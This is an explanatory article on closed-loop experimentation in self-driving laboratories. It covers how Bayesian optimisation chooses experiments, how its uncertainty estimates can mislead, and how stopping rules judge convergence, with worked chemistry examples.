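# Closed-loop autonomous experimentation: convergence, explored regions and human interpretation

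## What is a closed-loop experimental campaign?

A closed-loop experimental campaign is a series of physical experiments in which an algorithm chooses each experiment, machines carry it out, and the algorithm receives the result before choosing the next one. The campaign includes every experiment run towards one stated goal, such as a higher reaction yield. A laboratory that can work this way without a person deciding each step is called a self-driving laboratory. The term is most common in chemistry and materials science, where a single experiment can take hours and there are far too many possible recipes to try them all.

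Suppose a chemist wants to raise the yield of a reaction (the percentage of starting material that becomes the wanted product) and can vary the temperature, the reaction time and the amount of catalyst. In one round, the algorithm proposes 90 °C, 30 minutes and 3 mol% of catalyst (three molecules of catalyst for every hundred of starting material). Control software checks that these settings are within the permitted limits and that there is enough of each reagent, then schedules the experiment. Instruments work at different speeds, which complicates scheduling. In *Automated chemical synthesis. Part 4*, Chodosh, Kamholz and colleagues (1986) give the example of a reaction that needs sampling every 10 minutes when each analysis takes 15. Their apparatus diluted the waiting samples and stored them until the analyser was free.

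Pumps then fill the reactor, a heater holds the temperature, and after half an hour an instrument, here a chromatograph, measures what is in the vessel. The chromatograph separates the mixture into its components and produces a long trace of detector readings with a peak for each one. Software finds the product's peak, calculates its area and converts that to a yield of 63%. The trace also contains information about by-products, but the algorithm receives only the yield. A database stores the yield with the settings that produced it, and the algorithm updates its model of how yield depends on the settings, then proposes the next experiment.

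*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the same cycle from the algorithm's side. The algorithm fits a statistical model to a few initial results and uses it to score the untried settings. The laboratory runs the experiment with the best score, and the algorithm refits the model with the new result included. This is Bayesian optimisation, the usual method in such laboratories, but the loop works with any rule for choosing the next experiment.

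Feedback distinguishes a closed loop from ordinary laboratory automation. The introduction to *ChemOS*, a program for running self-driving laboratories, points out that in combinatorial chemistry, researchers design the whole set of experiments before starting. A robot may then perform thousands of them without any result affecting what comes next. A closed loop can still depend on people. Canty, Bennett and colleagues write in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that claims of operation without human intervention often leave out restocking and maintenance. Scientific American reported in *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (July 2026) that when a rack jams overnight at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the fault from bed.

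### The search space, the objective and the record so far

The search space is the set of all combinations of settings that the campaign is allowed to try. Suppose the chemist permits temperatures from 40 to 120 °C in steps of 5, times from 5 to 60 minutes in steps of 5, and catalyst amounts from 0.5 to 5 mol% in steps of 0.5. That makes 17 × 12 × 10 = 2,040 combinations. If the chemist has time and material for 60 runs, at least 97% of the combinations will stay untested, and any statement about them has to be inferred from the tested ones.

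The objective is the measured number that the campaign tries to raise or lower, here the yield. In the notation of Wakabayashi and Otsuka, a choice of settings *x* has some underlying response *f(x)*, and the laboratory records

*y = f(x) + ε*

where *ε* is noise. The noise includes instrument error, differences between samples that ought to be identical, and any wobble that the automatic data analysis introduces. Nobody knows the formula for *f*. The only way to learn about it is to run an experiment and look at *y*.

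The first six runs of the invented campaign might go like this, with the first three chosen at random to give the model something to work on:

| Run | Temperature (°C) | Time (min) | Catalyst (mol%) | Yield (%) | Best so far (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 1.0 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 105 | 45 | 4.0 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 2.5 | 44 | 48 |
| 4 | 90 | 30 | 3.0 | 63 | 63 |
| 5 | 85 | 40 | 3.5 | 61 | 63 |
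| 6 | 95 | 30 | 2.0 | 67 | 67 |

Plotting the last column against the run number gives the best-so-far curve, the most common figure in reports of such campaigns. Its height after *n* runs is the largest of *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, so it can never fall, whatever the algorithm does. Random guessing would also produce a rising curve. A level stretch means that no later run has beaten the record. This could be because the record is close to the best possible yield or because the later runs were all in the wrong region. The curve also uses the measured yield *y*, not the true yield *f(x)*, so the 67 in run 6 may be a true 65 raised by measurement noise.

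### What people decide before the first run

Before the algorithm makes its first choice, people make several larger ones. They decide which settings may vary and how far, what number counts as success, and how many runs the campaign can include.

Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, treat every discovery as a search and observe that the range of real possibilities is almost always much larger than the part a platform is allowed to explore. A common estimate is that 10⁶⁰ small molecules are possible from a handful of common elements, but a campaign might be given a fixed list of a few hundred, or one step of a synthesis with two or three adjustable conditions. Coley and colleagues see good reasons for such limits, because they build chemists' knowledge into the search and keep the experiments within what the machines can do. The limits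 also restrict what the campaign can find. If the search space contains only one solvent, no number of runs will show whether the reaction would work better in another.

The objective needs as much care. Canty and colleagues name two prerequisites for the closed-loop successes so far: well-defined limits on what is feasible or affordable, and a robust reward, meaning a score that tracks what the researchers want. A machine can't directly measure an aim like "optimise for sustainability". Someone has to translate it into toxicity scores, waste or material use, and people can dispute which measure to use in each case.

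For example, *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes small campaigns in which a commercial robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target. Each mixture totalled 250 microlitres, so the search space was all the ways of dividing that volume among the four liquids. An instrument measured how strongly each mixture absorbed light at three wavelengths, and the objective was the distance between those three readings and the target's. The budget was 48 rounds, which took about four hours. In the campaigns that used Bayesian optimisation, the first 12 mixtures were random and the algorithm chose the other 36 one at a time.

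The experiment used three wavelengths because the instrument already had filters for them. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that two mixtures can absorb equally at all three and still differ elsewhere in the spectrum. The algorithm would score both as perfect. This hardly matters for a test of laboratory equipment, but a paint manufacturer would want a different objective.

### From self-optimising reactors to present laboratories

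Closed-loop experimentation is older than its name. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* traces self-optimisation back to the 1970s, when it was used to tune analytical instruments. At the drug company Smith Kline & French, a team whose publications on automated synthesis go back to 1978 built a small glass reactor controlled by a minicomputer with about 48 kilobytes of usable memory. The computer read its experiments from a file. For a design fixed in advance, the user wrote the whole list and the machine shut down at the end of it. For a self-directed optimisation, the analysis program closed the loop by evaluating the results so far and adding a new experiment to the file. This repeated until the campaign reached a limit on runs or the response settled to within a preset tolerance. The forty measurements that Chodosh and colleagues reported in 1986, however, came from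 a fixed design, with the reaction rates worked out afterwards.

Sources disagree about which system came first. Clayton, Manson and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for the self-optimisation of chemical reactions*, identify the first documented self-optimising chemical platform as a reactor that made nanoparticles. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* credits deMello's group with introducing the concept for chemical reactions in 2007, but Chodosh and colleagues had described the full cycle two decades earlier. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces a separate line of work in biology, in which he took part. It begins with Adam, the first "Robot Scientist", which investigated what particular genes do in yeast. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the system chose experiments competitively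 with people, at a third of the cost of always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth of the cost of picking at random. The researchers already knew the answer in that test, because the task was to reconstruct parts of a model they had built. *The Automation of Science* (2009) reports that Adam generated and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, and that the researchers confirmed its conclusions by hand. King regards Adam's successor Eve, a drug-screening system of 2015, as the direct ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, but the Smith Kline & French reactor has at least as good a claim to the basic architecture.

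*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a free-roaming laboratory robot that searched for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. Over eight days it performed 688 experiments in a search space of ten variables and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started from. The starting mixtures are a natural baseline for measuring progress within a campaign, though a low one if they were poor.

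Laboratories now differ enormously in scale. Qin and colleagues' food-colouring campaigns ran to 48 experiments each, on commercially available equipment. Scientific American reports that an OpenAI system connected to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 different reactions for making proteins without living cells, and cut the production cost by 40% against a published benchmark. It ran those reactions in several rounds, each a very large batch. So the number of experiments in a campaign can be a poor guide to how often the loop closed. Under Bayesian optimisation, the food-colouring robot revised its plans 36 times in an afternoon, probably more often than the protein campaign did in total.

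### Three claims about a finished campaign

Suppose the invented campaign uses all 60 of its runs. Its best result is 88%, from a run at 95 °C, 35 minutes and 2.5 mol% of catalyst, and the best-so-far curve has been level for the last 20 runs. People tend to draw three conclusions from this curve at once, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

"This result is good" is a claim about one point in the search space. It means that these settings give about 88%, and that 88% on this measure is worth having. Repeating the run a few times would largely settle whether the settings give that result. Whether the result is worth having depends on the objective and on what the chemist could achieve before.

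The claim that nothing better exists in the search space covers the other 2,039 combinations, nearly all of them untested. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, a matching mixture was known to exist for each target, because they had made the targets by mixing the same dyes at random and measuring the result. For the third target, Bayesian optimisation settled on a narrow range of nearly identical reds, and its error levelled off at about five times that of its first campaign. It had not matched the target when the 48 rounds ran out. A second method, in which a language model chose the mixtures, matched the same target in round 11. Someone who saw only the Bayesian optimisation error level off, and did not know how the target was made, could easily have concluded that these dyes could not produce the colour.

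"We understand why" is a stronger claim still, because it concerns the cause. A chemist who knew why 95 °C works best could say something about a different solvent or a larger reactor, where the campaign has no data. Coley and colleagues list seven questions for judging how autonomous a discovery is, and the last is whether the outcome contributes to broader scientific knowledge. In the second half of their review, *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020), they allow that one could argue that even the best automated systems, though useful as laboratory assistants, had "yet to 'discover'". That judgement is six years old, and Adam does not fit it easily. But Adam began with competing explanations and chose experiments to tell them apart, whereas the yield campaign had no explanations to compare. Its 60 runs could show that yield falls above 100 °C without indicating whether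 the catalyst or the product decomposes there.

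## How does the algorithm choose the next experiment?

Bayesian optimisation chooses the next experiment by scoring each untried combination of settings on its predicted result and the uncertainty of that prediction.

The first few runs of the invented yield campaign were random. Random points can cluster in one corner of the search space and leave gaps elsewhere, so some laboratories instead use a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the space more evenly. People can also pick the starting runs by hand.

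### Predicting untried settings

The predictions come from a statistical model called the surrogate model, most commonly a Gaussian process. For each combination of settings, it gives a mean, which is the predicted result, and a standard deviation, which measures how far off the prediction may be. If the model is right, the true value has about a 68% chance of lying within one standard deviation of the mean. *Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) explains the mean as a weighted average of all the results so far and a starting guess, the prior mean. Results from nearby settings get the most weight.

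What counts as nearby depends on the kernel, a formula that converts the distance between two experiments into an expected similarity between their results. For a single setting *x*, a common kernel is

*k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²)*

where *s* is the standard deviation before there are any data and *l* is the length scale. Two experiments one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two length scales the correlation is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01, so a result has almost no influence on predictions that far away.

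Take temperature alone, and one result from the yield campaign: 63% at 90 °C. Suppose the prior mean is 50%, *s* is 15 percentage points and measurement noise is negligible. If *r* is the correlation between 90 °C and some other temperature, the predicted mean there is 50 + 13*r* and the standard deviation is 15√(1 − *r*²). The predictions depend heavily on the length scale:

| Temperature (°C) | Mean ± standard deviation, length scale 10 °C | Mean ± standard deviation, length scale 30 °C |
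| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 63.0 ± 0 | 63.0 ± 0 |
| 95 | 61.5 ± 7.1 | 62.8 ± 2.5 |
| 100 | 57.9 ± 11.9 | 62.3 ± 4.9 |
| 120 | 50.1 ± 15.0 | 57.9 ± 11.9 |

Software usually fits the length scale to the data by finding the value that makes the results so far most probable. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that a small dataset may not be enough to identify it. When an experiment has several settings, each usually gets its own length scale, because yield might change sharply with temperature but hardly at all with the amount of catalyst. The settings also need rescaling first, or a pressure in hundreds of thousands of pascals would outweigh a mole fraction that varies between 0.1 and 0.2.

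The kernel above assumes that the response is very smooth. Matérn kernels, a common default, allow rougher responses. Both fit abrupt changes poorly, such as when a different crystal forms above a certain temperature, because they use the same length scale everywhere. The model smooths over the jump and can underestimate the uncertainty nearby.

### Scoring the candidates

The acquisition function is the rule that turns a mean *μ(x)* and a standard deviation *σ(x)* into a score. The simplest to read is the upper confidence bound:

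*UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)*

People choose the weight *κ*. When *κ* is zero, the algorithm always runs the experiment with the best predicted result, which is pure exploitation. A larger *κ* favours settings where the model is uncertain, which is exploration. Snapp and Brown write the formula with the variance *σ²* in place of *σ*, so the same *κ* may weight uncertainty differently in different papers.

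*κ* matters most in a campaign with few runs and several settings. *Efficient Closed-loop Maximization of Carbon Nanotube Growth Rate using Bayesian Optimization* varied temperature, water vapour and the pressures of two gases to maximize the square root of the growth rate. According to Wakabayashi and Otsuka, it combined a Matérn kernel with the upper confidence bound and found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments.

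Expected improvement, the usual starting point, is the average amount by which an experiment should beat the best result so far, *y*_best. A result below the record counts as zero improvement, not as a loss. For a Gaussian process, Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, give it as

*EI(x) = σ(x)[ZΦ(Z) + φ(Z)]*, with *Z = (μ(x) − y*_best*) / σ(x)*

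where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *Z* and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of *Z*.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. Candidate A has a predicted mean of 71 and a standard deviation of 1, while candidate B has a predicted mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 8. For A, *Z* is 1 and the expected improvement is 1 × (0.841 + 0.242), or about 1.08 points. For B, *Z* is −0.5 and the expected improvement is 8 × (−0.154 + 0.352), or about 1.58 points, so the laboratory runs B.

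B has a 31% chance of beating the record, against 84% for A, but when B succeeds, it beats the record by about 5 points on average, compared with only 1.3 for A. The upper confidence bound also selects B if *κ* is 2, with a score of 82 against 73 for A, but it selects A if *κ* is below about 0.7.

The computer still has to find the highest score. It can score all 2,040 combinations in the yield campaign. For continuous settings, Snapp and Brown point out that scoring every combination of even ten values per setting becomes unmanageable beyond seven settings. They suggest scoring an evenly spread sample of points and then searching more closely around the best ones.

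### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

Now suppose the model wrongly gives B a standard deviation of 3 but still predicts 66. *Z* becomes −1.33, B's expected improvement falls to about 0.13, and the laboratory runs A instead. A much smaller error would have the same effect, because A has the higher expected improvement once B's standard deviation drops below about 6.5.

This kind of error can last because, if the model is too confident that a region is poor, the laboratory runs no experiments there that could correct it. If the model is too uncertain, the laboratory wastes runs on poor regions, but those runs at least produce data. The search therefore depends on accurate standard deviations as well as accurate predictions. In the temperature example, changing the length scale from 10 to 30 °C cut the standard deviation at 100 °C from 11.9 to 4.9, with the same single measurement. A wrong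 setting for measurement noise also distorts the standard deviation.

The prior mean has a similar effect, because predictions far from any data fall back to it. A low prior mean makes unexplored regions look poor. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a campaign to grow strontium titanate films in which the algorithm drew a new prior mean before each choice. It drew the value at random between the worst and best results so far, to stop the search from settling around a mediocre peak. The campaign produced high-quality films after 44 runs.

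### Running experiments in batches

Choosing one experiment at a time is impractical when each takes weeks. In *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, one round of cell culture took 40 to 45 days. The laboratory tested 48 conditions per round, so three rounds covered 144 of some 200 million possible combinations. Testing them one at a time would have taken more than 15 years.

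The 48 highest-scoring experiments tend to cluster around the same predicted optimum, so running them all would be wasteful. Snapp and Brown describe one remedy, in which the algorithm chooses the first experiment and then refits the model as if that experiment had already returned its predicted result. This lowers the uncertainty around that experiment, so the second choice usually falls elsewhere, and the algorithm repeats the process until the batch is full. In Thompson sampling, the algorithm fills each place in the batch by drawing one response surface at random from those plausible under the model and picking its highest point. The random draws make the choices vary.

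Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, ran 96 reactions per round in a search space of 88,000 possible conditions. Their first test was to find conditions that gave high yield and few by-products in a difficult nickel-catalysed coupling reaction. Two plates designed by chemists had reached a yield of only about 5%. The first plate of the automated campaign reached 51%, but this improvement was not due to Bayesian optimisation, because the plate came from a Sobol sequence and the model had no results yet. The chemists' plates each held 48 different reactions, run in duplicate, and used nickel compounds that proved to be among the less effective ones.

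By the fourth round the best results had stopped improving. For the fifth and last round, the algorithm proposed several reactions in toluene, a solvent it had hardly tried. The researchers instead switched the acquisition function to pure exploitation and reached a yield of 76%. They also ran the plate the algorithm had originally proposed, and it did worse. Their decision makes sense for a final round, since no later round could have used what an exploratory plate revealed.

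Exploration can also use up a whole round in the middle of a campaign. In the team's second nickel campaign, for a drug ingredient, the first plate gave yields above 50%. The second plate used lower temperatures, and none of its yields exceeded 12%. The third went back to higher temperatures with new combinations of solvents and other ingredients, and several reactions yielded more than 95%.

The algorithm learns less often when batches are large. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) compared batch sizes on 61 tasks built from existing measurements of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. For the same total number of experiments, smaller batches reached peak performance faster and found more of the best candidates. But in the cell-culture campaign, halving the batch would have added three rounds, or at least four months.

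### More than one objective

MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022), in *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, wanted palladium films that conduct electricity well and form at low temperatures, so that the films could coat plastics. These aims conflict because hotter processing usually gives better conductivity. Combining them into a weighted sum requires deciding how much conductivity to give up for each degree reduction in temperature before seeing the trade-off. No single weighting would have suited every use, because plastics differ in how much heat they can withstand.

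MacLeod and colleagues looked instead for the Pareto front, the set of results where improving one objective means worsening another. The algorithm measures progress by the hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a reference point that marks the least acceptable result.

For example, set the reference point at 280 °C and zero conductivity, and suppose there are two films so far. One forms at 200 °C with a conductivity of 1 (in arbitrary units), the other at 240 °C with a conductivity of 3. The first covers a rectangle 80 degrees wide and 1 unit high, and the second covers one 40 degrees wide and 3 units high. Together they cover an area of 160, counting the overlap once. A new film at 220 °C with a conductivity of 2 would raise the area to 180, even though it beats neither film on both measures. One at 250 °C with a conductivity of 2.5 would add nothing, because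 the 240 °C film is better on both. Expected hypervolume improvement, the acquisition function in the palladium campaigns, scores each candidate by the area it should add on average.

The laboratory varied the blend of two fuels, the ratio of fuel to oxidiser, the concentration of the solution and the annealing temperature. Each campaign began with eight hand-picked recipes, followed by more than 50 chosen by the algorithm. The team ran four campaigns, totalling 253 experiments, and found a clear trade-off between conductivity and temperature in each. A separate Gaussian process modelled each of these two objectives. The researchers assigned every conductivity measurement an uncertainty of 20%, close to the spread they had seen in repeated experiments. They assigned no uncertainty to temperature because they set it themselves.

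The front included conducting films made below 200 °C, whereas earlier work with this technique had needed 250 °C. The best recipe depended on the temperature. Below 200 °C the fuel had to be mostly acetylacetone, but at higher temperatures blends rich in glycine, the other fuel, also reached the front. The researchers then used three of the recipes to spray films onto larger areas of glass. The film made at 226 °C conducted about as well as films made by sputtering, a vacuum process, and the film made at 191 °C conducted about a twentieth as well.

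### Experiments that fail

Some experiments leave nothing useful to measure, because the wrong crystal forms or the film peels off. Researchers can exclude conditions that they expect to fail. Sin and colleagues removed every combination with a reaction temperature above the solvent's boiling point, which cut their search space from 120,000 combinations to 88,000. The algorithm has to learn about other failures as they happen.

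Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, compare several ways to do this. In feasibility-weighted selection, a second model uses past successes and failures to estimate the probability that each candidate will give a valid result. The algorithm then multiplies:

*score(x) = acquisition(x) × P(feasible | x)*

If A has a 95% chance of working and B only 60%, multiplying their expected improvements by these probabilities reduces them from 1.08 and 1.58 to 1.03 and 0.95, so the laboratory runs A. The requirement can also be a limit on a measured property. Wakabayashi and Otsuka cite a campaign that maximised the growth rate of silicon films while keeping five measures of film quality within acceptable ranges. A Gaussian process can predict such a measure, and the predicted mean and standard deviation give the probability that a film will fall within the acceptable range.

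A cruder method, floor padding, needs no second model. The algorithm gives each failed experiment the worst valid score so far. Wakabayashi and colleagues used it over 35 runs to grow films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide, and obtained the best electrical quality reported for films of that type. In Hickman and colleagues' simulated tests, floor padding had the lowest failure rate on three of four continuous surfaces, but it progressed more slowly towards the optimum than the more balanced methods. Through the kernel, each bad score also worsens the predicted scores of neighbouring settings, which does most harm when the optimum is close to a region of failures.

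This may be common. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* reports that in all the real-world benchmark problems it analysed, the best solution was on the boundary between designs that work and designs that don't. A search that avoided every failure would then miss the optimum. On one of Hickman and colleagues' surfaces, the algorithm considered only candidates whose probability of success was above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 80%, 16% of runs failed. At 50%, about half failed, but the search made better progress on average. At 20%, 84% failed and progress was worse than at either higher threshold.

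Researchers can weight the score by their own expectations in the same way. Wakabayashi and Otsuka also describe a campaign on lanthanum aluminate films in which researchers reduced the score of recipes unlikely to give equal amounts of lanthanum and aluminium. The campaign matched the target crystal spacing within 15 runs, while plain expected improvement needed 43 to do about as well. The best recipe was slightly outside the favoured range, and the algorithm could reach it only because the weight there was low but not zero.

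### When another surrogate works better

A Gaussian process suits a campaign with few results and a handful of numerical settings. Categorical settings, such as the choice of solvent, are harder to handle because the kernel depends on distances, and two solvents have no obvious distance between them. The simplest encoding treats methanol, ethanol and water as equally different from one another, although the two alcohols may well behave alike.

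Tree-based models avoid the problem. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts experiments by tests such as whether the temperature is above 100 °C, so it handles categories and sudden thresholds well. Wakabayashi and Otsuka cite a benchmark on several experimental datasets in which random forests did about as well as Gaussian processes with a separate length scale for each setting, and both did better than Gaussian processes with one shared length scale. The weakness of a forest is its uncertainty estimate, which is usually based on how much the trees' predictions differ. Far from any data, the trees may all predict the nearest known result, which makes the estimated uncertainty too low.

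*Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) argues against using Gaussian processes by default, partly because of the computation they require. The time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so doubling the data makes fitting take about eight times as long. This matters for a campaign like Snapp and Brown's, which tested more than 25,000 printed structures over two years, but not for one of 60 runs.

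Neural networks are most useful when the input is a molecule, a sequence or an image. Neural surrogates with Thompson sampling consistently beat Gaussian processes on Chaudhry and colleagues' 61 tasks. The networks worked from numerical descriptions of each molecule or sequence, produced by models already trained on large scientific datasets. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend checking a neural surrogate against a plain Gaussian process when there are only a few results from ordinary process settings, because a flexible network can fit the early results too closely and misjudge its uncertainty elsewhere.

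A neural network and a Gaussian process can also work together. In a search through 720 electrolyte recipes for lithium-metal batteries, a neural network converted each recipe into learned features, and a Gaussian process predicted battery lifetime from those features. After three rounds of learning, the average lifetime of the test cells roughly tripled.

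## When has a campaign converged, and when should it stop?

People may call a campaign converged because its best-so-far curve is flat, its proposals cluster together, its model predicts no further gain, or its chosen settings are close to the true optimum. Only the last means the search has succeeded, and nobody can observe it directly, so stopping rules have to rely on the other three signs or on a budget.

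The measure of success is simple regret:

*r = M − f(x̂)*

where *M* is the highest true value anywhere in the search space and *x̂* is the combination of settings that the campaign finally recommends. Suppose the best possible yield in the invented campaign is 91%, and the settings that measured 88% truly give 86%. The simple regret is 5 points, but the laboratory knows neither the 91 nor the 86. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, note that the algorithm never learns its own regret. Simple regret is useful in tests of methods, where researchers know the optimum in advance.

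### How the visible signs mislead

The yield campaign's best-so-far curve was level for the last 20 of its 60 runs. To see what that is worth, suppose the laboratory had picked all its settings at random and measured them without noise or ties. The best of *n + k* results is equally likely to come from any of the runs, so the chance that the last *k* bring no new record is

*n / (n + k)*

For *n* = 40 and *k* = 20, the formula gives 67%, the share of random searches that would produce a plateau at least that long. The formula is the same for every response surface, so under random sampling the length of a plateau adds no evidence about the optimum beyond the total number of runs. Each untested combination has a 1 in 61 chance of beating the best of 60 random runs, so on average about 32 of the 1,980 untested combinations would beat it, though perhaps only by a fraction of a point.

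Bayesian optimisation chooses experiments to improve on the best result so far, so a long series without improvement is more informative than it would be in a random search. But it is evidence about the regions the algorithm sampled. If the last 20 experiments were all within a few degrees of the best one, the plateau suggests that there is little room for improvement nearby and provides almost no evidence about the rest of the search space.

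Clustered proposals have the same limitation. The algorithm keeps proposing points in one area when its predictions there are high and its stated uncertainty elsewhere is too low to outweigh them. This happened in the food-colouring campaign that settled on nearly identical reds although a perfect match existed.

A confident model can be wrong because its confidence comes from the kernel as well as the data, and a longer length scale makes the model more certain without any new experiment. Bull (2011) points out in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* that a response can look smooth in all the results so far and still have a spike where nobody has measured.

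### Budgets and plateaus as stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of runs. Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, writes that the vast majority of Bayesian optimisation runs end this way. With a fixed budget, the laboratory can order materials and book instruments in advance, and a bad model can't end the campaign early. However, reaching the budget doesn't show that the solution is good, and the number of runs needed varies a lot between campaigns. In one of Wilson's simulated tests, with six settings and noisy measurements, half the campaigns had a good enough solution by run 65, but a fixed budget needed 227 runs for 95% of them to succeed.

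Another common rule stops the campaign after *k* runs in a row without a new best result. Researchers choose very different values of *k*. The tests in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) included *k* = 5, while *Why Not Looking backward?* (Li, Li and Li, 2023) tried values from 150 to 524. By the plateau formula, a random search that has done 20 runs has an 80% chance of going five more without a new best result, so a rule with *k* = 5 would often stop it almost at once.

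A third possibility is to stop when the algorithm proposes an experiment very close to one it has already run. *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses such a rule for systems without measurement noise, where repeating an experiment would be pointless. In a physical laboratory, a repeat can help to estimate the noise or confirm an apparent optimum, as Wakabayashi and Otsuka note.

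### Waiting until the model predicts little gain

A rule based on expected improvement stops the campaign when

*max EI(x) ≤ c*

where the maximum is over all candidate settings and *c* is a threshold chosen in advance. If the best candidate has an expected improvement of 1.58 points and *c* is 0.1, the campaign continues.

The maximum expected improvement doesn't fall steadily, because one surprising result can raise the predictions or the uncertainty elsewhere. Li and colleagues also attribute the fluctuations to numerical error, because the computer may not find the true maximum of the acquisition function. They saw large oscillations in this measure and two similar ones, and the range of values differed so much between problems that no single threshold suited them all.

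In *Determining Convergence for Expected Improvement-Based Bayesian Optimization*, Grunloh and Lee (2025) searched for the cheapest pumping rates at which six simulated pumps would keep contaminated groundwater out of the Yellowstone River. Expected improvement was low whenever the search briefly settled in a local optimum, which happened regularly from early on. A simple threshold on expected improvement could have ended the search within 50 runs, but the last big improvement came at about run 180. *Materials Informatics* (2026) illustrates the lack of a clear stopping criterion with physical experiments on high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in comparable amounts. It notes that expected improvement often gets close to zero in later rounds, and that the resulting numerical instability can disrupt the search for the best candidate.

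Grunloh and Lee's remedy is a control chart, which factories use to check whether a process is stable. The chart tracks a moving average of expected improvement on a logarithmic scale. It signals convergence when every average in a recent window lies within limits calculated from that window and at least one earlier average lies outside them. In the pumping problem, this happened at run 270.

Grunloh and Lee also compared the chart with five other rules on two standard test functions, with 50 searches on each. Only the chart and one other rule regularly found the optimum of both. On the harder function, the chart stopped too early once and needed about 60% as many runs as that other rule. But they had tuned the length of the window by hand on these same two functions, so the comparison probably overstates the chart's performance. The windows were also long, from 30 runs on the easier function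 to 93 in the pumping problem, so a campaign of 60 runs could hardly use them.

Li and colleagues use the last ten results instead. Their rule first checks whether the model predicts a single smooth peak in the region those results cover. If so, it estimates how much the best point in that region could improve on the latest one, and stops when this is small compared with the noise. In tests on computational problems, the rule saved up to about 80% of the budget with much less loss of quality than the alternatives. However, it can only establish that the campaign has reached the nearest peak. They also warn that an overfitted model makes the rule stop too soon, and an underfitted one may keep it from stopping at all.

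### Stopping when the solution is probably good enough

Wilson's rule asks the user for a tolerance *ε* (not the measurement noise, which had the same symbol earlier) and an acceptable risk *δ*. The campaign stops when, under the model,

*P(M − f(x̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ*

To estimate this probability, the computer draws many complete response surfaces that are plausible under the model, given the results. It finds the highest point of each surface and checks whether the candidate solution comes within *ε* of it. Suppose the chemist will accept a yield within 2 points of the best, with a 5% risk of being wrong. Wilson splits the risk evenly between the model and the sampling, so the candidate has to pass on at least 97.5% of the surfaces. If it passes on 980 out of 1,000, the campaign can stop.

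Wilson proved that the rule eventually stops and gives the promised probability if the model is correct. The proof assumes a continuous kernel and a search that would come arbitrarily close to every point in the search space if it ran forever. When Wilson gave the algorithm the correct kernel settings, such as the length scales, between 96% and 100% of simulated campaigns ended with a good enough solution, against a target of 95%. When the algorithm had to estimate them from the data, as a laboratory would, the success rate fell to 88% and 92% in two tests with four settings.

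The worst case was a standard six-dimensional test function. A third of the searches overestimated its smoothness and settled at a local minimum of −3.20, when the global minimum was −3.32. These searches failed because the tolerance was 0.1, and every rule would have met its target if the tolerance had been slightly larger. A chemist might not care about such a small difference, but on another problem the local optimum could be much further from the global one.

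Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, found a much larger drop. They simulated campaigns with six settings, 50 for each test, and a limit of 512 runs. The results at the lower of their two noise levels were:

| Stopping rule | Correct kernel settings: average runs (success) | Estimated kernel settings: average runs (success) |
| --- | --- | --- |
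| Stop at the first good enough solution, which only an observer who knows the optimum could do | 10 (100%) | 17 (100%) |
| Wilson's probabilistic rule | 14 (96%) | 8 (20%) |
| Gap between confidence bounds | 40 (100%) | 10 (18%) |
| Wang and colleagues' regret bound | 483 (100%) | 124 (72%) |

With estimated settings, Wilson's rule stopped after eight runs on average, less than half the number needed to find a good solution. At the higher noise level, its success rate was 92% with the correct settings and 18% with estimated ones. Wilson's own tests with estimated settings used fewer dimensions and a different acquisition function, so the number of settings may not be the only reason for the difference. But in both papers, the rule did worse when the algorithm had to learn the kernel from the results.

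The third rule in the table comes from *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022). It compares the most optimistic estimate anywhere in the search space with the most cautious estimate among the tested settings, and stops the campaign when the gap is small. For example, if no untried settings look likely to exceed 90%, and the best tested settings almost certainly give at least 86%, the regret is probably no more than 4 points. Noise can keep this gap large even when the campaign has found the optimum. In Wilson's noisier tests, the rule typically didn't stop the campaign before the budget ran out.

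Wang and colleagues' own rule calculates an upper bound on regret for campaigns that use the upper confidence bound. It was safer than the other rules, but slow. With correct kernel settings, it used almost the entire budget, although a good solution had appeared within about ten runs. It missed the 95% target on nine of the 14 test problems, including two where even the full budget was not enough to reach it.

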